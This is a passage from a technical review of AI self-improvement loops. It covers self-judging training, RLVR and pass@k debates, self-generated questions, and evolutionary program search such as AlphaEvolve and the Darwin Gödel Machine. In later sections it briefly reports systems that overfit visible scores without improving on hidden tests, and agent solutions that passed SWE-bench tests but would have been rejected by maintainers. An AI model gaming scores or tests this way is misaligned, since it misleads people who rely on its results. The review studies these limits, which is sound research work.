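| 4B, one round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| 4B, revising answers after its own feedback | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% (one round, no revision) | 72% |
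| 4B, easy puzzles, then puzzles with 4–5 people | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% (labels in both stages) | 62% |
| 12B, revising answers after its own feedback | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% (one round, no revision) | 87% |
| 1B, one round | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |

Qi and colleagues put the 4B model's shortfall at 8 to 13 points, but they compare every method with the 53.3% run, which also trained on harder puzzles. Compared with the closest labelled runs, the shortfall is about 4 to 9 points. The 12B model came within a point of its labelled counterpart, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The 1B result comes from the best of four thresholds for how confident the model's judgments had to be, and the other three left the model worse than before. Someone without the correct answers would not have known which threshold to choose.

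Repeating the process soon helped very little. Three rounds on the same easy puzzles took the 4B model from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1%, which is still below the 46.6% from a single labelled round. With correct labels in the third round alone, the score rose to 52.6%, so the model could still learn from these puzzles, but its own judgments were no longer much use for training.

In the two-stage runs, outside help mattered most on the harder puzzles. When the 4B model judged its own answers to the easy puzzles and had correct labels only for those with four or five people, it reached 53.3%, as high as with labels throughout. When it had labels for the easy puzzles and judged its own answers to the harder ones, it reached 48.0% at best. Its own judgment adequately replaced labels on puzzles it already solved 62% of the time, but not on puzzles it solved 31% of the time. This is a difficulty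 for a self-improving loop, which has to keep moving to problems its model usually gets wrong.

Some ability carried over to harder puzzles. On puzzles with six to eight people, which were never in the training data, the 4B model's success rate rose from 10.3% to 17.5% after one round and to 20.6% after the two-stage training. The closed loop therefore roughly doubled the model's success rate on these puzzles, but the model still failed about four times out of five. With labels in both stages, it reached 28.2%.

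### Why the gains stopped

Qi and colleagues also measured the judging directly, on 50 right and 50 wrong answers. The 4B model accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones. By the selection formula, this multiplies the odds of a right answer by only 1.24. The 1B model accepted 16 right and 15 wrong answers, for a multiplier of 1.07, which is almost no improvement. These samples are small, and training that also learns from rejected answers doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the figures fit the difference between the two models.

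The multipliers don't explain why the 4B model levelled off. After one round of training, it accepted 31 of the right answers and only 9 of the wrong ones, a multiplier of 3.4. The second round should therefore have been far more productive than the first, but it added only 2.6 points. One possible explanation is that a model can become a better judge on average while the errors left in its training data are increasingly tempting mistakes, the ones it accepts.

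The researchers interpret the gains as sharpening because, over three rounds, the 4B model's success on a single attempt rose by 13 points while its pass@32 stayed at about 78%. The flat pass@32 is weak evidence on these puzzles. A puzzle with n people has only 2^n possible answers, so 32 random guesses would solve nearly every two- or three-person puzzle and about 60% of the whole test set. The model could learn a new way of reasoning about the smaller puzzles without any effect on pass@32. Guessing is less likely to succeed on competition mathematics, where success on a single attempt rose from 75.8% to 78.3% while pass@32 stayed at about 94%. This supports the sharpening account, although pass@32 had little room to rise.

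Revision helps because it can produce answers that the model rarely gives at the first attempt. In a sample of 100 answers from the 4B model, one revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 right ones wrong. For the 1B model, revision gained nothing because it spoiled about as many answers as it corrected. The advantage of the 12B model suggests that closed loops work better as models get larger, but three models from one family are weak evidence. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, though larger than the 4B Gemma, gained only 2 points from its own judgments, compared with 13 from correct labels.

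The gains were also smaller when the training questions were more varied. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on 20,000 examples made from a general collection of reasoning questions, many of them without checkable answers, it gained 1.6 points on competition mathematics and lost 0.2 on school mathematics. Doubling the amount of self-judged data brought little further gain and lowered some scores. It is hard to tell how much poor judging contributed, because nobody had correct answers to compare the judgments with.

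### Stricter and better-trained judges

Part of the shortfall in a model's judgment may come from asking for it carelessly. A 27-billion-weight Gemma model's accuracy in judging Knights and Knaves answers ranged from 68% to 90% depending only on how the instructions were worded. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) uses the model being trained as a much stricter judge. The model first tries to reconstruct the question from the answer and checks whether the two questions match. It then checks the facts and logic, and finally whether the answer is correct. Each check runs five times, and an answer goes into the training data only if it passes every time.

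The selection formula shows why unanimity helps. Suppose a single check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If five checks were independent, all five would accept 59% of right answers and 0.24% of wrong ones, and the multiplier would rise from 3 to 243. But the same model makes all five judgments, so they are far from independent. A mistake that the model always accepts will pass five checks as easily as one. Asking several different kinds of question partly remedies this. A 4B model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series gained 4.9 points on two mathematics competitions with a plain "is this correct?" check repeated five times, and 8.4 points with all three kinds of check.

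After one round, the same model also gained 5.6 points in science and 4.2 in programming. The larger figures in the paper's abstract, 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3, each add two benchmarks together. Models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights also improved in all three subjects, by an average of between 2 and 5 points. These models had already been through extensive reasoning training, so improving them was harder than improving an untrained model. Applying the full set of checks to each new problem took up to 168 calls to the model, while the trained model did slightly better in five of six comparisons with a single call.

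Training on unselected answers made the 4B model worse at programming. This doesn't contradict the no-change result, because Lee and Liang sampled a limited number of answers at a temperature of 0.8 and removed malformed ones. They also describe an earlier method that improved programming by training on unselected output. Small sampling details evidently matter when nothing else separates good answers from bad.

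These are some of the best results for a model judging its own answers, but they come from one round, and the experiments in *Mind the Gap* and on the puzzles suggest that later rounds would add less. No correct answers entered the training data, but Lee and Liang used benchmarks with known answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep, so the process still relied partly on outside information.

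Another way to keep a loop going is to train the judge. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models, one to solve mathematics problems and the other only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. The copies trained as judges solved about as many problems as the copies trained to solve them. Averaged over six benchmarks, the judges scored 1.5 points and 1.0 point higher for the two smaller models and 0.5 points lower for the largest. They also wrote shorter solutions, with about a quarter as many tokens for the largest model.

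The benefit was much weaker in the other direction, from solving to judging. When the models judged solutions written by a different system, training as a judge raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46% to 62%, while training as a solver left it at 46%. Training as a solver made the middle model a worse judge but improved the largest model's judging by about 4 points. This is roughly what Sun and colleagues assumed. If developers train only for better answers, judgment tends not to keep pace, which closes the gap that drives the loop.

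Training the judge could keep the gap open, but Chen and colleagues took their labels from reference answers, as RLVR does, so their loop was not closed. A judge trained on questions with known answers could then judge answers to questions without them, so fewer checked answers would be needed. To sustain a loop, the judge would have to stay accurate on problems harder than the ones it trained on, which is where the 4B Gemma model needed correct labels most.

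## Whether training against outside checks adds new abilities

A proof checker or a test suite is as reliable on hard problems as on easy ones, so it avoids the main weakness of a model judging its own answers. But a check can only select from what the model produces. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) helps a model find solutions it could not have found before, or only makes it find those it could already find more often.

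### One training step

In each step of RLVR, the training program takes a problem, has the model write several answers (often eight) and runs the check on each one. It then adjusts the weights to make accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and the next step samples from the adjusted model. In a common version of the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each answer gets a push of

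(its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of the eight answers are right. Each right answer gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its push is +2.65, so a rare success has more effect than a common one.

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the average and every push is zero. The model therefore learns only from problems that it sometimes solves. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight contains a right answer about 0.8% of the time. Over 20 passes through the training problems, it would have only about a 15% chance of solving that problem at least once.

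### Getting a first success

The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal result that no method of this kind can improve a model that never produces a right answer. Developers have several ways around this limit.

One option is to give partial credit, such as a score of 0.6 for a program that passes six of ten tests. Answers can then differ in score even when none passes every test. The risk is that the model settles on a method that passes the easy tests and can never pass the others.

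A curriculum starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones as the model improves. Suppose practice on two-step problems raises the success rate on three-step problems from almost zero to one in 50. A group of eight answers then includes at least one correct answer about 15% of the time, which is enough to start learning from.

Developers can also begin with worked examples. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to predict the result of applying four functions in a row to a string of characters. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. A short period of supervised training on combined functions raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Together, the two stages used half the training budget of the failed run. The examples produced most of the ability and made the later reinforcement learning possible.

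When problems become too easy, developers can join them into harder ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) builds two-part problems in which the second part needs the answer to the first. After training on these, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. A loop can therefore make harder checkable problems from the ones it already has, although people still have to supply the originals.

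### The evidence that training only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared models trained with RLVR to their base models, the versions before that training. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion weights, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

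A base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. The base models were also already likely to write the reasoning that the trained models produced, though this test used only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

Distillation, by contrast, produced a model that beat its base model however many attempts each was given. It was trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system. A loop built around the strongest available model has no stronger teacher to copy, so it would have to get this kind of improvement from search, as AlphaZero did.

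### How a large number of attempts can mislead

Lucky guesses are one reason to be careful with pass@k when k is large. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once, given 1,024 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the AIME problems that each model got right less than 5% of the time. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one valid argument for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The sample is small, but the base models also caught up in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests, so lucky guessing can't explain the whole result.

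A more serious problem is that pass@k stops rising early, even if the model keeps improving. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts on average, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is already practically 100%. A small increase in p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k at 256, this factor is about 198 when p is 0.1%, but less than a trillionth when p is one in eight. Training on problems the model already solves now and then can hardly raise pass@256, but it can lower it, because the habits it reinforces may displace rarer approaches that other problems need.

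Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on a 7-billion-weight mathematics model in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, mostly early on, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Some of the gains may be luck, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

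They then trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO provides no training signal on these problems, so they gave each wrong answer a fixed penalty, which shifts probability from the wrong answers to all other outputs. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their final method also includes some problems the model occasionally solves, but excludes those it solves often.

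| Model | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| After GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| After the new method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The new method kept most of the gain on single attempts without the loss at 256 attempts. This result is weaker evidence that training expands what a model can solve, because the 10-point gain on AIME 2025 comes from only three of its 30 problems, and pass@256 barely changed on the three larger benchmarks.

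*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model's earlier training. It only sharpened a model that had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. Applied directly to a partly pretrained model, it also raised pass@32. The suggested reason is that the second model had no worked solutions to draw on and had to find its own. But 32 attempts is a small number for testing whether an ability is new, since base models sometimes need hundreds to catch up with trained ones.

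### Combining skills the model already has

In the ProRL paper of May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier training had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, but on some mathematics benchmarks pass@k did not improve at large k. The starting model had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so some of the abilities that appeared in training may have come from that stronger model.

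With ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows exactly what a model learned during pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing a task. They taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to use 25 functions that change strings of characters, each with a meaningless name such as "func_16". Later problems hid the definitions and asked for the result of applying several functions in turn. If one function removes vowels and another reverses a string, "planet" becomes "plnt" and then "tnlp". The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the training combinations.

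| Further training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

After practising on problems that combined two functions, the model also improved on problems with three, and its accuracy with four rose from 1% to 15%. With five, its lead over the model that knew only the functions grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite pattern. Guessing can't explain the growing lead, because a random string is almost never the right answer. The model's errors also changed. Before this training, most came from ignoring one of the functions. Afterwards, the model followed the order correctly,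 and most errors came from carrying out a single function incorrectly.

The middle row of the table is a reason for caution about data loops. Imitating selected correct answers, the simplest form of self-training, hardly worked here, even though the model wrote new answers in every round. Reinforcement learning also uses the wrong answers, which may account for some of the difference between the two methods.

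Models seem to need practice in combining skills to solve problems that require more than one. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but stayed near zero on most problems that needed two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

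In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 − 14 + 18. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and use arrangements of steps they had not practised, though some deeply nested arrangements remained difficult.

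### When the method itself is missing

Combining known steps is easier than finding a different way to solve a problem. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested this with arithmetic that wraps around after 10, so 10 + 1 = 0. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, working backwards gives 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = 10, so the starting number is 10.

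In one experiment, some copies of a small Qwen model learned to reason only forwards, others only backwards, and a third group learned both methods and chose between them at random. All three groups began at about 80% on easy problems. Reinforcement learning on harder problems then raised the copies that knew both methods to at least 95%, as they learned which method suits which problem. The forward-only copies stopped at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%. Neither group discovered the other method, although a person would see it as the same arithmetic in the opposite direction. The experiment used one small model and up to 1,000 training steps, so it can't show that discovery never happens, but people who expect self-improving loops to stop would predict failure in this situation.

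*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found the same boundary with programs that simulate moving objects. After training, the model wrote fully correct programs 60% to 70% of the time for combinations of features it had not practised together, up from almost zero. Its success rate stayed near zero on simulations that needed a new principle, such as motion that repeats perfectly.

Even the results on combining steps are in dispute. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand found that supervised examples created this ability and that reinforcement learning preserved it without extending it to longer combinations. A handful of examples was enough if no shortcut could solve them, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. Yuan and colleagues also tested a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, as Ma and Anand did, so the disagreement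 probably comes from the tasks or the training, but nobody has yet shown which.

The claim that RLVR only sharpens existing abilities is too strong. The best evidence against it comes from artificial tasks, where models trained on short combinations learned to reliably complete longer ones that the base model almost never completed. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, 2026) describes this as building reliable strategies out of weak ingredients. But these experiments give little sign that RLVR produces a method whose ingredients the model lacks. Nearly all of them used models with at most 32 billion weights. AI companies train much larger models on far more problems and don't publish comparable tests, so RLVR could add more to their models than these experiments show.

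### Why sharpening can matter more than its name suggests

Whether people call a change sharpening or a new ability depends on how many attempts they were willing to pay for. Suppose training raises the chance of a right answer from one in a million to one in two, which counts as sharpening. At 20,000 tokens per attempt and $10 per million tokens, the average cost of finding one right answer falls from about $200,000 to 40 cents. On a benchmark that allows 256 attempts, the problem would almost certainly appear unsolvable before training and solvable afterwards.

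The effect is larger when answers are steps in a larger task. If a task needs two independent steps that each succeed once in 1,000 attempts, both succeed together once in a million. If sharpening raises each step's success rate to one in two, the whole task succeeds one time in four. If a check can recognise success on the whole task, the next round can then train on it directly. Repeated sharpening can therefore greatly extend what a model can do, as long as each round makes some harder problems solvable often enough to train on.

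The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed works against this. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and search are most useful on problems the model solves only rarely, which are the ones it can lose the ability to solve during ordinary training. Stopping training early helps. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised single-attempt success on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

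### When the model writes the problems

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both proposes and solves coding tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model must work out whichever is missing. Running the code confirms that a task is valid and provides the correct answer, so the check is independent of the model. The model earns rewards for solving tasks and for proposing useful ones.

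The developers reported large gains, including about 15 points on mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-weight coding model that had practised only on code. The model used no human-written training problems, although people had written its pretraining text and designed the programming language. Running the code guarantees correct answers but doesn't show whether a task is worth learning from, so the model's ability to keep inventing useful tasks is probably the limit.

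R-Zero, also from 2025, has no such check. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct, which makes this a closed loop. The Challenger is rewarded for questions that leave the Solver uncertain and penalized for repeating itself, according to *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026). R-Zero's developers reported a gain of about 6.5 points in mathematics for a model with 4 billion weights.

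The gains did not last. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether 200 questions from each of five rounds made sense, and found that the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. R-Zero's filter made this worse. To select problems of suitable difficulty, it keeps a question if the most common answer gets between 30% and 80% of the votes. But a question with missing information also produces scattered answers, so it passes as a hard problem, while the filter removes clear questions that the Solver answers too consistently. When the researchers trained on repaired versions of the faulty questions, the final model averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5% when trained the same way on the originals, so bad questions were part of the cause.

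Other loops of this type vary in how long they keep improving. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), models that learn to search for information using questions they write themselves made most of their gains within about 50 training steps, and later rounds added little or nothing. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that average accuracy was still rising after five rounds in a loop for models that handle images. R-Zero's questions had mostly become invalid after the same number of rounds, so the number of rounds alone doesn't determine when a loop fails.

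AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, has the strictest check of these systems. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program verifies every step. Before training, a language model translated about a million mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them with a search like AlphaZero's, and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. Many translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a precise statement that can serve as practice, whereas a badly written question in R-Zero may have no answer.

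For especially hard problems, AlphaProof trains again before answering. A language model writes a very large number of variants of the problem, such as special cases and simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof practises on these until it can solve the original, so it can learn from easier problems when it has had no success with the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. This took days of computing, far longer than contestants get, and people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Someone must also state a problem formally before the search can begin, so the method doesn't by itself decide which questions or definitions are worth having.

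### Transfer to tasks without a checker

Gains can carry over from one checkable task to another. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to combine string functions, and its success at Countdown with three numbers also rose, from about 17% to 35%. The model had already learned the basic Countdown skills. A version with the same string training but without those skills failed completely at Countdown. The training seems to have taught a general way of combining steps, which helps only when the model has already learned the steps themselves.

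Much of AI research, such as choosing an experiment or deciding whether a result is interesting, has no quick check. There is less evidence about such tasks, partly because measuring progress on them requires expert judgment. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Maggie Huan and colleagues, compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics showed little benefit in other areas. In a controlled comparison using only mathematics problems, gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects much better than gains from imitating worked solutions, which often damaged general abilities. The tests outside mathematics still had scoring rules, so the results show that gains can transfer to untrained tasks, but not whether they transfer to tasks that are hard to score.

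The weak judgment that METR found in its November 2026 tests is more direct evidence, because the newest models have been trained heavily on checkable problems. If that training carried over fully, judgment should not lag this far behind. Some transfer is still likely, because breaking a task into parts and noticing mistakes help with almost any long piece of work, but a model can do both well and still fail to identify which results are worth having.

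Developers can try to extend the checks instead of relying on transfer. For example, they can write criteria for a good research proposal and have a model score proposals against them. This provides a reward for reinforcement learning, but the reward again depends on a model's judgment.

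## What search with automatic scoring has discovered

Scoring a model's output with an outside program can improve results without retraining the model. Search loops, which keep the model fixed and save its best work, have produced new mathematical results and slightly reduced the cost of training Google's models. It is less clear how much the model contributed, because people choose the problem and write the scoring program.

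### The evolutionary loop

Most of these systems imitate evolution, with computer programs in place of organisms. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's version, which works as follows:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function. The starting program can be very crude.
2. The controlling software picks one program from a store, along with a few other good ones for inspiration.
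3. The software puts these programs, their scores and some instructions into a prompt.
4. The model proposes changes to the chosen program.
5. The scoring function runs the new program, often on quick tests first and on expensive ones only if it does well.
6. Promising programs go into the store with their scores, and the process returns to step 2.

The store deliberately keeps some variety, because a search that only ever changes its single best program can get stuck.

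Saving partial progress greatly reduces the number of attempts a search needs. AlphaEvolve's best-known result took 15 successive changes to the program. If the model had a 1% chance of proposing each change, the chance of getting all 15 in a single attempt would be one in 10^30. If the store keeps each change as soon as it appears, the search needs about 100 attempts per change, or 1,500 in total. This works only if the intermediate programs score better than their parents, or at least stay in the store, so a search can easily miss an improvement that needs several changes that don't help on their own.

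### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's FunSearch used this kind of loop in 2023 to make progress on the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension such that no three points lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. People had written the program that builds the set one point at a time, and the model wrote only the short function that sets the order in which the program tries points.

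FunSearch used small models and millions of samples, and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change hundreds of lines of code, needs only thousands of samples and works better with stronger models.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method with fewer that worked for ordinary numbers and extended to larger matrices in the same way. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48, using complex numbers. Applied repeatedly to matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. It is less useful for matrices of real numbers, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications.

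Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, though sometimes by very little. For example, it lowered the best known bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

AlphaEvolve made a kernel (a small program that runs on AI chips) used in training Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search replaced months of engineering work with days of automated experiments. If the kernel now runs at 1.23 times its old speed, it must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. To keep gaining at this rate, Google would need to keep finding other parts to improve.

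### What the model and the search contribute

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. On matrix multiplication, it did worse when it used only a small model, when the prompt lacked background information, and when it always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. They published these results only as curves averaged over three runs, but both the model and the evolution appear to matter.

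Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that two much simpler methods often do as well as code evolution. One samples many separate programs from a model and keeps the best. The other repeatedly prompts the model for a new batch of programs, each time including earlier programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. The researchers compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the Gemini 2.5 family.

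| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Separate programs | Repeated batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| An autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| An uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

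The method with repeated batches matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and the method with separate programs did so on four. Each ShinkaEvolve result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The sphere problem is the main exception to the general pattern, and it is one of the two problems on which Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without evolution. But ShinkaEvolve also uses evolution and did worst on this problem, so AlphaEvolve's advantage may have come from a larger budget or more expert guidance.

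*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The most common type of change was to numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematics runs and tuned only their settings with standard optimisation software, allowing 24 tests per program. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the run's final result. A language model is therefore an expensive way to do much of the later work in a run. Its more distinctive contribution is changing a program's structure. These changes were less common, but they were more likely than most others to raise the score.

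They also returned to 36 points where a search had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but in the median case its new programs reached 76% of the original score. The model could therefore repeat most of the gain from the material in the prompt.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better program. On programming contest problems with hidden tests, two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted, meaning they improved the visible score without a matching improvement on the hidden tests.

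### What people contribute

The results for the uncertainty inequality in the table show how much the statement of a problem matters. All four methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. Rewriting the problem improved the bound about 20 times as much as searching the original version had. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found a particular circle packing in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three without them.

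Most of AlphaEvolve's new mathematical results came from problems suggested by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to state them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the scoring program. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. DeepMind says the system can handle large classes of problems with little expert supervision of each one. Both accounts could be right if the early work on how to state problems carries over to later ones.

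These searches support the view that a limited model can drive discovery. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 models, which were far from broad human-level ability. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and getting good results with freely available models. But in all these cases people chose what to optimise, and they usually decided what form an answer could take.

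### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve keeps everything it learns during a search in its store of programs. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model while it works on a problem, so that each attempt can also change how it makes the next ones. Reinforcement learning usually aims to raise the average score, but TTT-Discover aims for a single excellent answer, because a discovery needs only one.

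Suppose one version of a model always scores 90, while another scores 50 on 99% of attempts and 100 on the rest. The second version averages only 50.5, but in 1,000 attempts it will almost certainly score 100 at least once. TTT-Discover therefore favours the most promising solutions, even if the model's typical answer gets worse.

In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best known results on almost all the problems they attempted, at a cost that METR later described as trivial. Their method trains a model to solve one problem, and the training doesn't have to help with others, so a lasting improvement would still require distilling the results into a later model.

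TTT-Discover relies on scores that show which of two imperfect answers is better. Many tasks are scored only as pass or fail, so until the first success, the scores can't show which attempts are better. *Test-Time Self-Distillation*, by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, proposes a way to keep training the model on such tasks, so that it can learn from more failed attempts than would fit in a prompt.

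### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the model fixed and searches for better software to put around it. It starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, the system picks a stored agent, which studies a record of its own failures and rewrites part of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. It also stores weaker agents that still work, since agents derived from them may perform better.

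Over 80 rounds, success rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and began comparing several attempted solutions before choosing one. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

When the original agent made all the changes, the results improved less. This suggests that earlier improvements helped produce later ones, which doesn't normally happen in a search such as AlphaEvolve's. But the agents couldn't change the model's weights, the tests or the procedure that chose which agent to modify. Better tools can make fuller use of a model's ability, but after that, further progress requires a better model.

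Two findings suggest discounting the benchmark gains a little. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 review in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests. Gideoni and colleagues found that automatic searches for agent designs can select designs that scored well by luck. On competition mathematics, the selected designs did worse than asking a model several times and taking the most common answer. Such luck is unlikely to explain a gain of 30 percentage points, but it can make small gains look real.

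Later systems let more of the process change. EvoX, from March 2026, adjusts its search strategy during a run. Pelleriti and colleagues studied EvoX and three other systems, and found that all four kept adding back code they had deleted.

### Whether discoveries have become more frequent

Reports about individual systems mostly describe successes, so they reveal little about the overall rate of discovery. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined that rate in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a note METR published on 14 August 2026. They used AI agents to collect and analyse public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and optimisation, looking for a change in pace around January 2026. They checked the results but warned that mistakes probably remain.

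Reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, changed most sharply. The last column of the table is a full-year projection based on the pace so far.

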